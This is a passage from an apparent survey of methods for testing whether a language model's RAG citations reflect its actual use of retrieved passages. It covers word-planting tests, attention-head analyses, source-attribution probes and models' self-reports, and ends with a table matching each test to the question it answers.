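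Copying the vector at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was the same in both. That vector apparently recorded that the same name had appeared in the document. The vector at the answer token was not among the most decisive. A 20% increase in the strength of the components that favoured citing also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with little effect on whether the answers were correct. So the decision to cite seems to rely heavily on matching names, and it can change while the answer stays the same. This evidence comes from one model, and the copying experiments used only one sentence template.

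Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to move citations by planting a few words in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

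This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on a web dataset. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, they did not increase how often the answer cited it again. The answer did so in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words, and every time in the control without them, because they had selected passages for that reason.

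The planting test shows that copied wording can attract a citation. It doesn't show that the original citation to the Ledger article was unfaithful, or that the model ignored the planted words when it wrote the second answer. The model could have used those words, since they were in the new prompt and state half of the claim.

### Heads that read the context and heads that recall facts

If context and memory reach the answer through different attention heads, we may be able to distinguish them without editing the passages. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used AttnLRP to calculate how much positive relevance each head receives when the model gives an answer, under two conditions. In the open-book condition, the prompt contains a document with a false answer and the model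 repeats it. In the closed-book condition, there is no document and the model answers correctly from memory. Each head's score is

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\bigl[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\bigl[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\bigr]$$

where $R_h(y)$ is the head's relevance for answer $y$ and each expectation is an average over questions. The 100 heads with the highest scores are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads.

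Disabling in-context heads mainly harmed answers that needed a document, while disabling parametric heads mainly harmed answers from memory. On Llama, disabling 20 heads of the relevant type lowered recall (how much of the correct answer appears in the reply) by 14% to 64%, depending on the test. Disabling random heads had almost no effect. Disabling 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as disabling 100 retrieval heads chosen by attention weight.

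The separation isn't complete, because disabling in-context heads also harmed closed-book answers. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by dividing the in-context heads further. Some are retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the document, while others are task heads, which process the question. They tested three types of head by intervening on them:

| Heads | Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | Recall with random heads |
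|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Copy their output from a biography with a question into one without a question | 95% | 18% |
| Parametric | Copy their output from a sentence about one person into a question about another | 39% | 7% |
| Retrieval | Force their attention onto a poem title hidden in a biography | 93% | 16% |

In the task-head test, the heads carried over a question about education from another prompt, and the model answered with Tim Berners-Lee's college, which came from the biography. Task heads therefore have a large effect on the answer without supplying any of its content, like the instruction to answer in capitals. In the parametric test, head outputs from a sentence about the computer scientist John Backus made the model call Helena Bonham Carter a computer scientist, so those heads carried a fact.

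These results show what the heads can do when researchers force them to activate. To identify the source of a particular answer, Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. The probe measures how strongly each retrieval head promotes a given answer token and combines these measurements in a weighted sum. It distinguished tokens that came from the document from those that came from memory with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98.

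To locate the source, they weighted each retrieval head's attention map by the same values and took the position with the highest total. That position held the right token in 97% of cases on Llama, 96% on Mistral and 84% on Gemma. Averaging the maps without these weights was about 10% less accurate, so including what the heads write helped. An AttnLRP backward pass was more accurate, at 96% to 99%.

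These results are very good, but they come from an easy version of the problem. The document's answer always conflicted with the model's memory, and the right position was always a copy of the answer. The tests don't cover paraphrases or documents that agree with what the model knows. How heads are classified also depends on the method. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) defines "contextual heads" as heads that control the model's overall attention to the context. In Llama-3.2-3B, only five of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

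### Can a probe work without a conflict?

Brink and colleagues object that tests like this don't distinguish where an answer came from from how a model resolves a conflict. They trained their probe on prompts with only one possible source, removing a name from the passage if the model could produce it from memory and leaving it in otherwise. The probe takes the model's hidden vectors as input, and its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, reached 0.96 (1 is perfect). A classifier given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain part of this result but not most of it.

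When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it doesn't simply detect whether a passage is present. Its accuracy was lower, at 0.72, when the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage. A more complex probe scored 0.54, close to chance.

When both the passage and memory could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage. In the substitution experiment, Qwen2.5-7B also followed the edited passages for 87% of the values it knew (191 of 220). The datasets and methods differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that these models usually rely on a passage when they have one. Brink and colleagues had no independent labels for the answers the probe classified, so they couldn't check individual attributions.

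### Asking the model

A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four Qwen and OLMo models answer that question in *Context or Knowledge*. Each model answered a simple factual question with a document in the prompt, then had to say whether its answer came from "context" or "knowledge". Between the two steps, the researchers edited the model's cache, which stores the keys and values from the text so far.

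Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the report. Copying the question-and-answer part from a run with a different document always changed the report to match the other run's, even though the question and answer were word-for-word the same. The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering, not on attending to the document again.

Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether this records that the model used the document or only that a relevant one was available. When a document said that Paris is the capital of France, the models gave "context" as the source, although they could also have answered without the document. The main experiments included only runs in which the report matched the type of document, so they don't measure how often such reports are true.

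### Which test answers which question about a citation?

Someone who only needs to know whether a claim is true can read the cited passage and ignore how the model produced the claim. The other tests are for people who need to know whether the model relied on its documents, for example because the documents will change.

| Question about the citation | Test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support the claim? | Comparing the claim with the passage | The text |
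| Would the claim be less likely without the passage? | Deletion | Log-probabilities, with one run per passage |
| Would the claim change if the passage gave another value? | Value substitution | A replaceable value and a new answer |
| Did the model probably know the value already? | Comparing the disputed token with and without the passages | Log-probabilities from two runs |
| Will the citation move to copied wording? | Planting words in another passage | A new answer and a control |
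| Did retrieval heads copy this token, and from where? | A probe on retrieval heads | Access to the model's internals and a trained probe |
| Does the model report using the document? | Asking it | One more question |
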